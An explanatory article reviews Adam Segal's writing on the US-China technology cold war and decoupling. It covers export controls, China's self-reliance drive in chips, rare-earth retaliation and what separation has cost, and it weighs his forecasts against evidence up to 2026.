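# Adam Segal on the US–China technology cold war and decoupling

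## What did Segal mean by a technology cold war?

Adam Segal is an American political scientist who studies Chinese technology policy and conflict in cyberspace. He directs the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a research institute in New York. Between 2018 and 2020 he argued in essays, blog posts and interviews that the United States and China were entering a "technology cold war." He meant a long contest over technologies that both governments regard as vital to their security and growth, in which each would try to depend less on the other. Decoupling, the usual word for that effort, means reducing the trade, investment, supply chains, research ties and movement of people that link the two countries' technology sectors.

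According to his staff biography at the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal earned a doctorate in government at Cornell and wrote about missile defence and nuclear weapons for the Union of Concerned Scientists before joining the council. His books include *Digital Dragon* (2003), on high-technology companies in China, and *The Hacked World Order* (2016), on how states use cyberspace against one another. From April 2023 to June 2024 he worked at the State Department, where he led development of its international cyberspace strategy.

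### How dependence came to look dangerous

In *A U.S.-China Tech Cold War?*, a podcast interview for the Carnegie Council (Stewart, 2019), Segal said that probably no two countries had gained more from the globalisation of science and technology. China received foreign investment and know-how as companies moved their supply chains there. The United States got lower costs from the same supply chains. It also recruited students and researchers from China and India for its doctoral programmes and laboratories, because few American-born students went on to degrees in physics or engineering. In *Impact of the Increasingly Contentious U.S.-China Relationship on Technological Development and Innovation*, written for a Georgetown University forum around late 2018, Segal saw artificial intelligence repeating the pattern, with researchers travelling between Silicon Valley and Zhongguancun, Beijing's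 technology district.

Both governments then decided that the arrangement left them too exposed. China had long wanted independence. A 2006 government plan made "indigenous innovation", the replacement of foreign technology with Chinese technology, a national aim. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor with the US National Security Agency, revealed that American intelligence services had accessed millions of people's data through American companies, and Chinese officials took this as proof that foreign equipment was a security risk. In April 2018 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications gear that relied on American chips, forcing it to cease its major operations. Trump reversed the decision in June, but this did little to reassure Chinese officials.

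Americans mainly feared losing technology through theft, forced transfer and purchase. Segal cited figures from the research firm Rhodium Group, which counted six Chinese deals for American semiconductor companies, worth $214 million, from 2000 to 2013, and 27 bids, worth more than $37 billion, from 2013 to 2016. Officials also worried about running telephone networks on Chinese equipment. Segal dated the change of mood to the end of the Obama administration. In his conversation with Stewart, he said it may also have had a domestic cause. The global system had rested on the assumption that the United States would keep moving into newer industries as it gave up older ones, from furniture to televisions to semiconductors to online platforms. But the platforms hired very few people; Instagram, he recalled, had 15 or 20 employees before its sale.

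Asked in late 2018 why the US and China were coming into conflict, Segal described Beijing's fear of foreign suppliers and said Washington now felt "basically the same way" (Asia Experts Forum, *Adam Segal on U.S.-China Competition*). In the Georgetown piece, he thought rivalry might speed up some technologies, but that it was too early to weigh that gain against the harm from separating the two countries' systems. At first glance, he thought the US faced the larger long-term risk, because Beijing already had the policy tools for this kind of competition, while Washington would struggle to find new ones and could no longer count on domestic agreement about funding research and public universities.

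### The 2018 essay on the internet

Segal first wrote about the problem at length in *When China Rules the Web*, an article about the internet that Foreign Affairs published in August 2018. It described the plan of Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, to turn the country into a "cyber-superpower". The plan reflected four priorities. The leadership wanted a domestic internet that helped the economy grow without letting people organise against the Party. It also wanted to stop relying on foreign suppliers, to be protected from cyberattacks, and to get other countries to accept "cyber-sovereignty", the principle that each state may govern the internet within its own borders as it chooses.

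Cyber-sovereignty put China at odds with the American model, in which technical bodies, companies and civil society groups run a single global network together with governments. China preferred to settle the rules at the United Nations, where governments have the most say and where it could win developing countries' votes.

Much of the essay deals with less formal kinds of influence. At the 2016 meeting in Vienna that defined the specifications for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, the Chinese company Huawei had twice as many representatives as any other firm. A country that shapes a standard can collect royalties from everyone who builds on it. ZTE was working in more than 50 of the 64 countries along the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Besides laying cable, it sold surveillance and data analysis to some foreign cities. Segal wrote that Beijing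 had often failed to turn business into political influence, and he expected the Chinese presence mainly to reinforce authoritarian governments' existing desire for control. He told Stewart much the same about Huawei, saying that buyers who wanted to censor asked the company for help and it provided it.

Segal thought China had "a good chance of succeeding" and that, whatever Washington did, the future of cyberspace would be "much less American and much more Chinese". He wanted the United States to join allies in pressing Beijing to open its market, to offer developing countries an alternative to working only through the UN, and to talk to China directly about how states should behave online. He expected these steps to shape the trend without reversing it. In *The Internet Was Created in the United States*, a note introducing the essay, Segal (2018) warned readers absorbed by Russian election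 hacking that China was the "more decisive, long-term threat".

American restrictions appear in the essay mostly as obstacles to Chinese companies. The idea that Washington might itself cut ties with China as a strategy came a few months later.

### The phrase and the policy tools

In *Year in Review*, his CFR post on the events of 2018, Segal summed it up as "the year that started the U.S.-China tech cold war." He offered "decoupling" and "weaponized interdependence" as other names for the same upheaval. Weaponized interdependence means that a country that controls the hubs of a network can use them to spy on others or cut them off. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of export controls, quotes the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who describe American power of this sort as "a spider at the heart of a global web".

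This vocabulary was still new in 2018. A lecturer at UC San Diego recalled in 2019 that talk of a "trade war" had turned into talk of a "technology war" by the end of 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological Decoupling* (2022) that his 2018 prediction of a Chinese-led and an American-led internet was novel enough to make headlines around the world.

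Three policy tools recur throughout Segal's writing on the subject:

- **Export controls** are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers, or require a licence for it. At the end of 2018 Segal expected the Commerce Department to extend them to "emerging and foundational technologies", a category that Washington had yet to fill in.
- **The Entity List** is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which companies may sell American technology only under licence. The department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on it in May 2019. In October, as Segal (2019), in *Year in Review 2019*, recorded, it added 28 Chinese companies and government bodies, among them the AI firms SenseTime and Megvii, for their part in repression and surveillance in Xinjiang.
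- **Investment screening** is the review of foreign purchases of domestic companies on security grounds. In the United States an interagency body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), does this work, and a law of 2018 gave it wider power to examine investments in "critical technologies".

In *Seizing Core Technologies*, Segal (2019) reported that Chinese analysts saw the investment limits, the measures against Huawei and the new export control laws as parts of a single strategy of containment, the name of America's policy towards the Soviet Union. By the end of 2019, Segal was using the term himself to describe an effort that had spread well beyond Huawei.

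### The argument of the 2020 essay

"The Coming Tech Cold War With China" appeared on the Foreign Affairs website on 9 September 2020, eight weeks before the American presidential election. An institute at Peking University circulated an abridged translation, Segal (2020), *即将到来的中美技术冷战*, on 25 September. The word "coming" seems inconsistent with Segal's earlier claim that the cold war had started in 2018. Near the end of the article, he explains that the previous three years had been a prelude. By the autumn of 2020, both governments had a strategy and were preparing for a long contest.

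Segal starts with the Trump administration, which after three and a half years had arrived at a policy of competing with China across all of technology. It had cut Chinese companies off from their suppliers, barred transactions with some of those companies and begun to police undersea cables. He found the execution patchy, improvised and sometimes harmful to America's own capacity to innovate. He saw three complementary aims behind the policy: to stop technology flowing to China, bring high-technology supply chains home and revive innovation in the United States.

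Segal predicted that a new president would probably keep those aims and change only the means. A different administration might replace blanket bans on Chinese apps such as TikTok with strict privacy rules for all apps, regardless of where they came from. It might find allies willing to cooperate on standards, intellectual property and 5G. It might also change immigration policy so that fewer talented researchers went to Canada or Europe instead.

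China was already responding by speeding up work on semiconductors and other "core technologies", those whose foreign supply an adversary could cut off. It was also enlisting its private technology companies in the effort and drawing closer to the Belt and Road countries, and it kept open the option of retaliating against American firms.

Segal did not say which country would come out ahead, and he doubted that either necessarily would. In the short run, he expected a divided technology world to slow innovation and cost a great deal of money. Each country also had a weakness to overcome. China's top-down industrial policy led to waste and duplication, and decades of support for its chip industry had not closed the gap with the United States. The US Congress had produced many bills to support research and chipmaking, but the two parties still had to agree on a course and stick to it for years.

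The essay's passages on privacy law, allies and immigration mostly illustrate how a successor might vary a policy whose direction was already fixed, though they read like recommendations and Segal favoured such measures elsewhere. His outright prescriptions are few and general: the parties should reach a lasting consensus, and Washington should adapt to Beijing's moves as Beijing was adapting to Washington's. He does not say whether the split is a good idea. He came closer two weeks later, when Huang (2020), in *Adam Segal on the Technology Cold War*, asked him whether a fragmented technology sector would serve American interests. Segal replied that it served some of them, because moving certain supply chains home closed real security gaps, but that a split market worked against another long-standing American aim, a free and open global internet.

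Segal had decent grounds at the time for predicting continuity. He had noted support in both parties for checking China across a growing range of technologies, and he traced the worry to Obama's last years in office. In December 2020, after Joe Biden's election, he repeated the forecast in Segal, Economy and colleagues (2020), *How 2020 Shaped U.S.-China Relations*, saying that policy would probably become more multilateral and more closely tied to domestic economic plans, "but still oriented toward competition with China".

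### Does the metaphor fit?

In March 2019, Segal told Stewart that the Cold War metaphor "slightly doesn't work" because supply chains had not joined the American and Soviet economies and people had not moved back and forth between them. That September, when Clarke (2019) asked him in *Adam Segal on the US-China Tech War* whether the term was accurate, he answered "Generally, yes" and called it "a pretty good term". But he repeated his earlier objection and added that the Cold War had been far more militarised.

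Segal had three reasons for using the term. The US and Chinese governments treated certain technologies as important to both economic and national security. The competition over these technologies was becoming global. And the world was increasingly likely to split into spheres of influence, with some countries building on American platforms and standards and others on Chinese ones.

Third countries were already under pressure. In *Year in Review* Segal described how the United States, Japan and Australia tried to stop Huawei from laying a submarine cable to Papua New Guinea. The government there decided it could not abandon a project more than half finished. One minister said any Australian or American concerns about cybersecurity were "for the big boys to worry about".

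Other writers have argued more forcefully that interdependence between the US and China weakens the cold war comparison. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists agrees and adds that a cold war framework reduces a complicated relationship to two opposed camps. Richard Danzig and Lorand Laskai, in Johns Hopkins APL's *Symbiosis and Strife*, also contrast the Soviet case with the Chinese one, though they find that memories of the Soviet Union shape the wish to decouple in both Washington and Beijing.

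The US and Chinese economies were entangled, while Washington and Moscow had very little to decouple. That objection is correct, but it weakens Segal's use of the phrase less than it seems to. He was describing two economies starting to separate, so the term fits the direction of change better than it fit conditions in 2019, and it fits better with every tie that either side cuts. The parallel is also fairly close for export controls. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* draws lessons from it for the controls on China.

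The spheres of influence are the shakier part, since in 2019 they were still largely a forecast, which Segal himself had qualified. When an interviewer for the Asia Experts Forum asked him in late 2018 about a "technology Iron Curtain", he said that one already existed to some extent. Chinese users had WeChat and Alibaba, Americans had Facebook and Amazon, and most people on either side would hardly notice a further split. But he expected other poles as well. Europe was shaping markets through its data protection law, and India had its own ideas about how companies should store and use data. He thought the real competition would be for places such as Brazil, Indonesia and Africa. Segal never quite reconciled this expectation of several poles with the "two distinct technology systems" he thought possible a few weeks later.

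## How did Segal expect China to respond, and was he right?

Segal expected American pressure to speed up China's long-standing drive for self-reliance. He dated the drive's current form to the 2006 science and technology plan, which he described to Stewart as "of two minds". One half was the techno-nationalist programme of indigenous innovation, which set up 18 science and engineering "megaprojects" and steered Chinese buyers from Cisco, IBM and Apple towards Huawei, Inspur and Xiaomi. The other half borrowed from Silicon Valley and covered venture capital, intellectual property and ties between universities and industry. Segal counted at least eight provisions in it on small and medium-sized technology businesses.

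The first half won political support, and officials never carried out the second. Segal told Stewart that China might have taken the other path, and that the choice had "nothing to do with us". If so, Washington did not start the drive and cannot expect to end it by easing off. Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025) put the turning point in the same year in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a Rhodium Group study for the US Chamber of Commerce. They found that Chinese policy came closest to market methods between 1998 and 2006, before Beijing revived industrial policy.

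In 2015 Beijing published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that covered ten sectors, from electric vehicles to aircraft. An official advisory body added a roadmap with more than 250 targets. The best known, which Segal cited in his 2018 essay on the internet, was that by 2025 Chinese firms would make 70 percent of the chips Chinese industry used. The Trump administration responded with a 25 percent tariff on 1,300 kinds of product that it linked to the plan.

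In March 2019 Premier Li Keqiang gave his annual speech to China's legislature without mentioning Made in China 2025. But he still promised to support advanced manufacturing in the same areas, and the state planning agency's draft for the year favoured much the same industries. Segal saw no evidence that Chinese leaders had given up their belief in self-reliance, and expected them to concede only marginal changes in a trade deal. He read this correctly. According to Boullenois and colleagues, the policy carried on under names such as "high-quality growth", and tax benefits for innovation grew by an average of 28.8 percent a year from 2018 to 2022.

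### What the ZTE ban exposed

Segal's main example of Chinese dependence was the ZTE ban of April 2018. ZTE had illegally shipped American goods to Iran and then violated the settlement agreement, so the Commerce Department imposed a seven-year ban on American firms selling it parts and software. The company survived because Washington lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine.

The Iranian shipments hardly mattered to the Chinese analysts whom Segal read. They saw that one American department could close one of the world's largest telecommunications manufacturers, and took this as clear evidence of containment. Days after the ban, Xi for the first time called core technologies "important instruments of the state". He also said that the Chinese people must "cast aside the illusion and rely on ourselves", as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recounted in 2019.

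Companies complied. Jack Ma of Alibaba compared a firm without core technologies to someone building a roof on another person's walls. By the end of September Baidu had released an AI chip, Huawei had unveiled a 7-nanometre processor and Alibaba had opened a semiconductor division. (Fewer nanometres means a more advanced manufacturing process.) Yet China's chip imports rose from $270 billion in 2017 to more than $300 billion in 2018.

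### Domestic development

In *Seizing Core Technologies*, Segal saw five Chinese responses taking shape: more domestic development, better protected supply chains, new foreign sources of technology, diplomacy, and continued theft by hacking. He wrote most about domestic development. Beijing had raised $100 billion to $150 billion in public and private money for chips, and Chinese firms were building or planning 30 new factories or production lines.

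Segal updated the evidence in a September 2020 essay in Foreign Affairs. Beijing had announced $1.4 trillion for "new infrastructure" such as 5G networks and data centres, and a new $29 billion chip fund. Chinese firms were adopting open-source chip designs, which American suppliers could not withhold. Xi had introduced "dual circulation", an economic strategy that gives more weight to domestic demand and technology. Segal still thought quick breakthroughs in semiconductors were unlikely.

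State-led investment in chips did arrive, passing $150 billion by 2024, according to *Made in China 2025*, a staff paper by Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025) for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China. They judged that China had broadly met its goals in about half of the plan's sectors, including electric vehicles, electrical equipment and ships, but not in chips. Under the roadmap, Chinese suppliers were to meet half of domestic chip demand by 2020, but they met 16.6 percent. The staff expected about 30 percent for 2025, far below the 70 percent Segal had cited.

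Such scores depend heavily on how success is measured. Blaugher and colleagues report that the South China Morning Post counted 86 percent of the targets as met, while the European Union's chamber of commerce in China found technological leadership in only three of the ten sectors. The chip projections were also far too optimistic from the start, so missing them is weak evidence of how far the industry has come. In older types of chip, which go into cars, appliances and many weapons, China's share of world production capacity rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023.

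Segal's caution about breakthroughs applied mainly to the most advanced chips, and there it has held up fairly well. The biggest surprise came in 2023, when SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produced a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei sooner than many specialists had expected. Export controls kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, out of China, so SMIC used older deep ultraviolet machines and exposed the same layer several times. This method wastes more chips and raises the cost of each good one.

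Progress since then has been slower. SMIC also made Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, the most advanced Chinese-made chip when it appeared in late 2025. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis compared its performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Ariel Lee, 2026) describes a teardown that found more circuitry packed into the same area, but on a process still in the 7-nanometre class and well behind foreign rivals in efficiency. The processor Huawei unveiled in August 2018 was already a 7-nanometre chip, made by Taiwan's TSMC. Seven years later, Chinese factories had reached roughly the class of chip that Huawei could once order from abroad.

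China has done better in AI chips, at least in sales. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese designs took 41 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas the American firm Nvidia had held at least 90 percent before 2023. Individual Chinese chips remain much weaker than Nvidia's, so Huawei links hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity. The main constraint is manufacturing. Chinese chipmakers want to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years, and SMIC is testing the first Chinese-built immersion deep ultraviolet lithography machine. A laboratory in Shenzhen has a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, though Chan thought practical use was probably years away.

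Beijing's own account is more optimistic. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), a September article in the state-run Global Times, reported that Huawei expected its next AI processor in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and that the memory maker CXMT had begun mass production of a new generation of chips. These are real signs of momentum, but Huawei's planned release date is weaker evidence than a teardown of a finished chip.

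China is less far behind in AI itself. Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the American ones, and credited Chinese laboratories with original work on getting more out of scarce computing power. Segal had been more sceptical in *CFR Master Class With Adam Segal*, a November 2020 briefing for members of the Council on Foreign Relations. He granted that China led in facial recognition and some quantum technologies, but thought it had yet to create new industries from scientific discoveries.

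One part of Segal's diagnosis that has held up is his warning that top-down programmes would produce waste and duplication. Boullenois and colleagues found plenty of both, as local governments backed the same industries. A year later, the Chamber of Commerce's preface to *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026) described Beijing as "doubling down" despite these problems.

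### Supply chains, foreign sources, diplomacy and theft

Segal's second forecast was that Chinese companies would shield their supply chains from sanctions. Huawei was already doing this. It was stockpiling Japanese components, had reportedly asked two Taiwanese firms that package and test chips to move most of that work to the mainland, and was talking to TSMC about shifting some production to Nanjing. Chan reported that Huawei has since gone further and now coordinates a network of Chinese chip factories and equipment makers to replace foreign suppliers altogether.

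The third forecast has a more mixed record. Chinese investment in American technology firms fell from $18.7 billion in 2016 to $2.2 billion in 2018 as Washington tightened its screening, and Segal expected the money to go elsewhere. He pointed to Europe, where Tencent had bought the Finnish games company Supercell for $8.6 billion, and to Israel, where Chinese technology investment reached $325 million in the third quarter of 2018. But he noted that European governments were writing their own screening rules and that Germany had just vetoed a Chinese takeover for the first time.

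Since then, much of the foreign technology that mattered has reached China by other routes. SMIC bought older chipmaking machines that the controls did not cover. Chan listed smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad among the likely reasons Chinese AI laboratories have kept up. Boullenois and colleagues described a route missing from Segal's list, in which Beijing pressed foreign companies to manufacture and do research inside China in return for access to its market. This cut imports of memory chips and some medical equipment, but China still relied on foreign firms, so it did not become self-reliant in Segal's sense.

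Segal expected Beijing to use diplomacy to present Chinese technology as a benefit to everyone and American policy as the threat. Huawei's chairman, Guo Ping, had already argued that Washington opposed the company because its equipment made American spying harder. Free AI models have probably helped this message most. Chinese firms release many of their best models for anyone to download and adapt, and Chan found that downloads of Chinese models had overtaken those of American models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models.

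The last of the five responses was stealing trade secrets by hacking. Xi and Obama had agreed in 2015 that neither government would do this, and Chinese hacking dropped for a while. Segal suggested that it resumed because Beijing had either wanted only a pause while it moved the work from the army to more skilled hackers in its Ministry of State Security, or decided that a country facing containment gained nothing by keeping the agreement. By the November 2020 briefing, he thought the hacking deserved more attention from Americans because it was concentrated on semiconductors and vaccines, and Chinese firms seemed to be getting better at using the stolen information.

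Later evidence supports the general forecast, though much of it concerns methods that Segal's 2019 paper did not mention. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported large campaigns of distillation, in which a laboratory trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chan attributed some of China's progress to distillation but said it could not explain all of it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack in which AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to McGuire, Duffy and colleagues in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of forecasts by six CFR fellows. The attack shows that state hacking continues, but it does not show that the hackers' purpose was commercial theft.

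### Retaliation

The five responses did not include cutting off supplies to the United States. In September 2020 Segal wrote that Beijing was still holding back from retaliating against American firms. Two months later, in the CFR briefing, he described Xi's broader aim of freeing China from other countries' leverage while keeping them dependent on Chinese supply chains, so that Beijing could apply leverage itself. In a speech that April, which Blaugher and colleagues quote, Xi had said that China must "tighten international production chains' dependence on China" and build a deterrent based on its ability to cut off supply.

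Beijing eventually used that ability on raw materials. In 2024 it banned, in principle, exports to the United States of goods related to gallium, germanium and antimony that have both civilian and military uses. In April 2025 it began controlling exports of some rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets. That October it extended the controls to products containing even traces of certain rare earths, as Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) reported.

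Trump and Xi struck a truce within weeks. China paused the October measures, and in exchange Washington agreed to roll back a recent expansion of its curbs on Chinese companies, Fortune (2025) reported. In November 2026 Beijing extended the pause by two months, to January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It did the same for the suspended ban on gallium and the other metals, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The April 2025 licensing system remained in place, and Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* found it largely unchanged after the two presidents met in May 2026.

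Segal identified the motive five years in advance, though in his 2020 essay he expected China's response to hit American companies. This response has had a clearer effect on American policy than any of China's others, because it made Washington give up a restriction. The short extensions also keep the threat in place.

### Do controls slow China down or speed it up?

In *Seizing Core Technologies*, Segal argued that American actions had exposed China's weaknesses and would therefore "accelerate efforts" to remove them. He told Stewart more bluntly that "there's no way we're going to slow the Chinese down." In January 2026 Chris McGuire, a colleague at CFR, took nearly the opposite view, calling export controls "the only U.S. tool capable of slowing China's AI development." He said they had helped American firms gain a seven-month lead.

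The two were partly talking about different things. McGuire meant AI models, which need large numbers of advanced chips now, while Segal meant the effort to make such technology at home, which takes decades. Chan accepted that controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making computing power scarce, and that they may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. Blaugher and colleagues thought that controls had "likely further delayed" an advanced chip industry in China. Segal's remark to Stewart was therefore too strong, though his claim about acceleration may still be right.

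State investment funds grew more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020, before Washington imposed country-wide chip controls in October 2022, which fits Segal's view that Beijing needed no prompting. The Wire China, a business magazine, argues instead that self-sufficiency was not a primary goal of the original Made in China 2025 and that worsening relations with the West forced planners to put more emphasis on it. That is hard to reconcile with the plan's requirement of 70 percent self-sufficiency in core components and materials.

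American export controls brought Chinese chipmakers customers, after years in which the Chinese government had supplied money. CSET reported in 2019 that Chinese technology companies had adopted self-reliance reluctantly. They kept buying from Nvidia for as long as they could, and Chinese AI chips rose to 41 percent of the market after the controls began.

Comparing sectors is less conclusive. China did well in electric vehicles and ships and badly in advanced chips, as one would expect if the controls worked. But it also fell short in commercial aircraft and new materials, which Blaugher and colleagues blamed on entrenched foreign leaders, high entry costs and closely held know-how. China also missed its 2020 chip target, before the 2022 controls existed. McGuire's seven-month figure is also hard to attribute to the controls alone, since American firms have far more money as well as better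 chips. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

The best test of Segal's view is what happens when Washington relaxes a control, as it did by letting Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to China. If US pressure drives China's push for self-reliance, Chinese firms should buy the chips and the push should weaken. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026) that Beijing has so far hesitated, partly because it fears new security risks. This supports Segal only somewhat, because Hsiao added that Beijing expects Washington to turn competitive again, and years of controls may have led it to expect that.

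If Chinese laboratories with plenty of H200s close the gap with American ones faster than those without, that would support McGuire. It would also help to track orders for Huawei's chips when Nvidia's are freely available. If those orders collapse, the controls were protecting Chinese chipmakers from competition, and the acceleration Segal expected was real but depended on American policy.

### What Segal was watching in 2026

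Segal took no side in this dispute in his own contribution to the January 2026 collection. He wrote that no single account fit Chinese AI, because it varied by province, sector and the mix of state support and private initiative. He suggested that American policymakers watch four things.

Segal's first question was about innovation and diffusion, or breakthroughs and how widely they spread. He thought diffusion might matter more in 2026, though it is harder to measure. The second was how far the armed forces and security services were adopting AI, including for cyberattacks and influence campaigns. The third was the position of private companies, which do most of the work while the Party presses them to serve self-reliance. The last was uptake abroad. Segal expected individual firms to make most of the decisions about adoption, and to care whether a system worked with their existing payment,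 identification and privacy arrangements as well as whether the model was free.

Segal offered no forecasts comparable to the five he made in 2019, and asked for "some humility about what we think we know is happening in China." Progress in chips, for example, is hard to judge because Chinese producers have reasons both to exaggerate it and to hide it. They face pressure at home to announce successes, but they know that foreign governments are looking for ways to hold them back.

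## How much separation did Segal support, and what did he count as overreach?

Segal supported partial decoupling, which limits separation to technologies that carry a specific security risk and keeps other ties. In an October 2019 panel discussion, which Brookings published as the transcript *The U.S.-China Technology Relationship in Flux*, he said that where a technology or supply chain leaves the United States exposed, "you decouple a little bit," and other sectors carry on as before. Two weeks earlier he had told Clarke that security sometimes outweighs economic interest, but that such cases were "pretty specific" and officials had to consider each technology in its strategic setting.

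Segal thought the 2018 reform of CFIUS, the body that screens foreign investment, was useful. A Defense Department report from early 2017 had persuaded many people in Washington that Chinese investors were getting around the old rules by buying into American start-ups. But he favored cooperation in research on climate change and pandemics, telling Clarke a few months before Covid-19 appeared that "you want as many smart people working together" as possible.

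Segal wanted the government to draw up a list of technologies with the private sector, and did not offer his own. The government would then tell allies and Beijing where it would compete and where it would cooperate. At Brookings, he doubted that Washington could do this, because officials were writing rules with little understanding of their second- and third-order effects on supply chains, and nobody was clearly in charge. He also wondered whether the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the State Department had the same technologies on their lists of concerns.

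Another panellist, Abraham Newman, called decoupling "a bad word" and preferred to discuss specific vulnerabilities. Segal agreed, but he had noticed that Trump administration officials were starting to describe the Party, the state and Chinese technology companies as inseparable. On that view, anything that helps a Chinese company also helps the army and the surveillance system, so there is no obvious point at which to stop decoupling. Segal thought full decoupling was unrealistic, but he could see it becoming some people's goal. He saw nothing to gain from treating every Chinese advance as a risk.

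### What he feared from going too far

Segal told Clarke that competition could slow discovery everywhere, including in China. He also worried that overly broad controls would hamper American industry without stopping China, and that Chinese scientists would stop coming if officials overreacted to the threat of espionage. He agreed that Washington could slow China only at the margins, and thought it would do better to advance its own technology as fast as it could.

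At Brookings he repeated his earlier guess that the United States would probably lose more than China, adding as a reason that American innovation had depended on openness.

### Huawei and TikTok

Clarke interviewed Segal four months after Huawei went on the Entity List. Broadcom, Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx had stopped supplying the company almost as soon as it was listed. Some American suppliers had since resumed sales, arguing that the listing did not cover products they made abroad. Segal expected the lasting damage to be in chips and in software, where Huawei's replacement for Google's Android was not as good and had few apps.

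Clarke asked whether Huawei's survival showed that decoupling was the wrong approach. "It depends on what the goal is," Segal replied. If some officials wanted to kill Huawei, they had failed, and they would have needed foreign help they were unlikely to get. If the aim was to punish the company for violating sanctions, the listing had worked, because it had damaged and frightened Huawei. The campaign to turn other countries against its equipment had produced mixed results.

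His judgement has held up well. In 2020 Washington extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which cut Huawei off from its main manufacturer, TSMC. This hurt Huawei far more than the original listing, but the company survived and now helps to organise China's chip industry. His answer is also useful in practice, because a control that succeeds as a punishment may still fail to hold back a country's technology.

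TikTok and the messaging app WeChat posed a different problem because the technology was coming into the United States. Trump ordered bans on both in August 2020. Segal's essay the next month offered the alternative of strict privacy rules for every app, which fits his approach. If the danger is that an app collects sensitive data, a general law addresses that directly and also covers American companies that sell such data.

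Joe Biden moved partway toward Segal's position in June 2021, when he withdrew Trump's orders and set up a review of apps with links to foreign adversaries. In 2024 Congress again based policy on the owner's nationality, passing a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the American business or face a ban. Segal's alternative, a privacy law, would not have addressed one of Congress's worries, that Beijing could influence what TikTok shows its users. Ownership matters to that risk, so a privacy law could have met only part of the case for a ban.

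### The programme at home

*Innovation and National Security* (Manyika, McRaven and Segal, 2019), the report of a Council on Foreign Relations task force that Segal directed, is the fullest statement of what he wanted Washington to do instead. Manyika, McRaven and Segal called for restoring federal research funding to its historical average, which meant raising it from 0.7 to 1.1 percent of GDP, or from $146 billion to about $230 billion a year in 2018 dollars. They argued that although private companies had increased their own spending, they would not take on basic research that was so expensive and risky.

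The task force also proposed up to $20 billion a year for universities for five years, along with 25,000 undergraduate scholarships and 5,000 graduate fellowships in science and engineering. Foreigners who earned a master's degree or doctorate in those fields at an American university would receive permanent residence. The task force also wanted the Pentagon and other agencies to adopt commercial technology faster.

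The report accepted that China had exploited American openness, and it supported efforts to protect intellectual property. But it asked for "targeted—rather than sweeping" measures against theft from universities, and accused the Trump administration of harming American innovation by "over-weaponizing trade and investment policy." On controls, it argued that "slowing China down is not as effective as outpacing it."

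It is slightly unclear how far these are Segal's own views. The foreword to the full report names him as its author, but Manyika and colleagues were writing for a group of 20, whose members endorsed its general thrust and "not necessarily every finding." Six of them added separate or dissenting views. Many members came from technology companies or venture capital firms, which benefit from open markets and skilled immigration. This makes their agreement less surprising, though it doesn't mean the recommendations are wrong.

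A week or so after the report came out, Segal asked whether it was enough but left the question open. He told a Brookings audience that the task force had taken "all the old knobs" of American innovation policy and turned them "to 11." Senators such as Mark Warner and Marco Rubio were already discussing something closer to industrial policy, in which the government backs particular industries.

### What separation has cost

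In his 2020 essay, Segal cited a Deutsche Bank projection, made when the conflict had barely begun, that a technology war would cost more than $3.5 trillion over five years. Economists have since measured what happened to companies, and their figures are smaller and more informative.

In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues used supply-chain records to find American firms that sold to any of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes on the Entity List and two related lists. They compared these suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry that had no such customers. When a Chinese customer was listed, its American supplier's shares fell by 2.5 percent more than otherwise expected. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion. The suppliers'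 revenue, profitability and employment also fell relative to similar firms, and banks tightened their lending to them.

The suppliers even dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would resell to listed ones. Three years later, the suppliers still had not replaced the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly countries. Meanwhile, the targeted Chinese customers were finding new Chinese suppliers and buying more from foreign companies outside the American rules. This is very close to the self-inflicted damage Segal had warned about.

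But the losses do not seem to have hurt innovation so far. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant drop in capital spending, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation. The $130 billion figure is also based on share prices, so it leaves out any security gains for the country.

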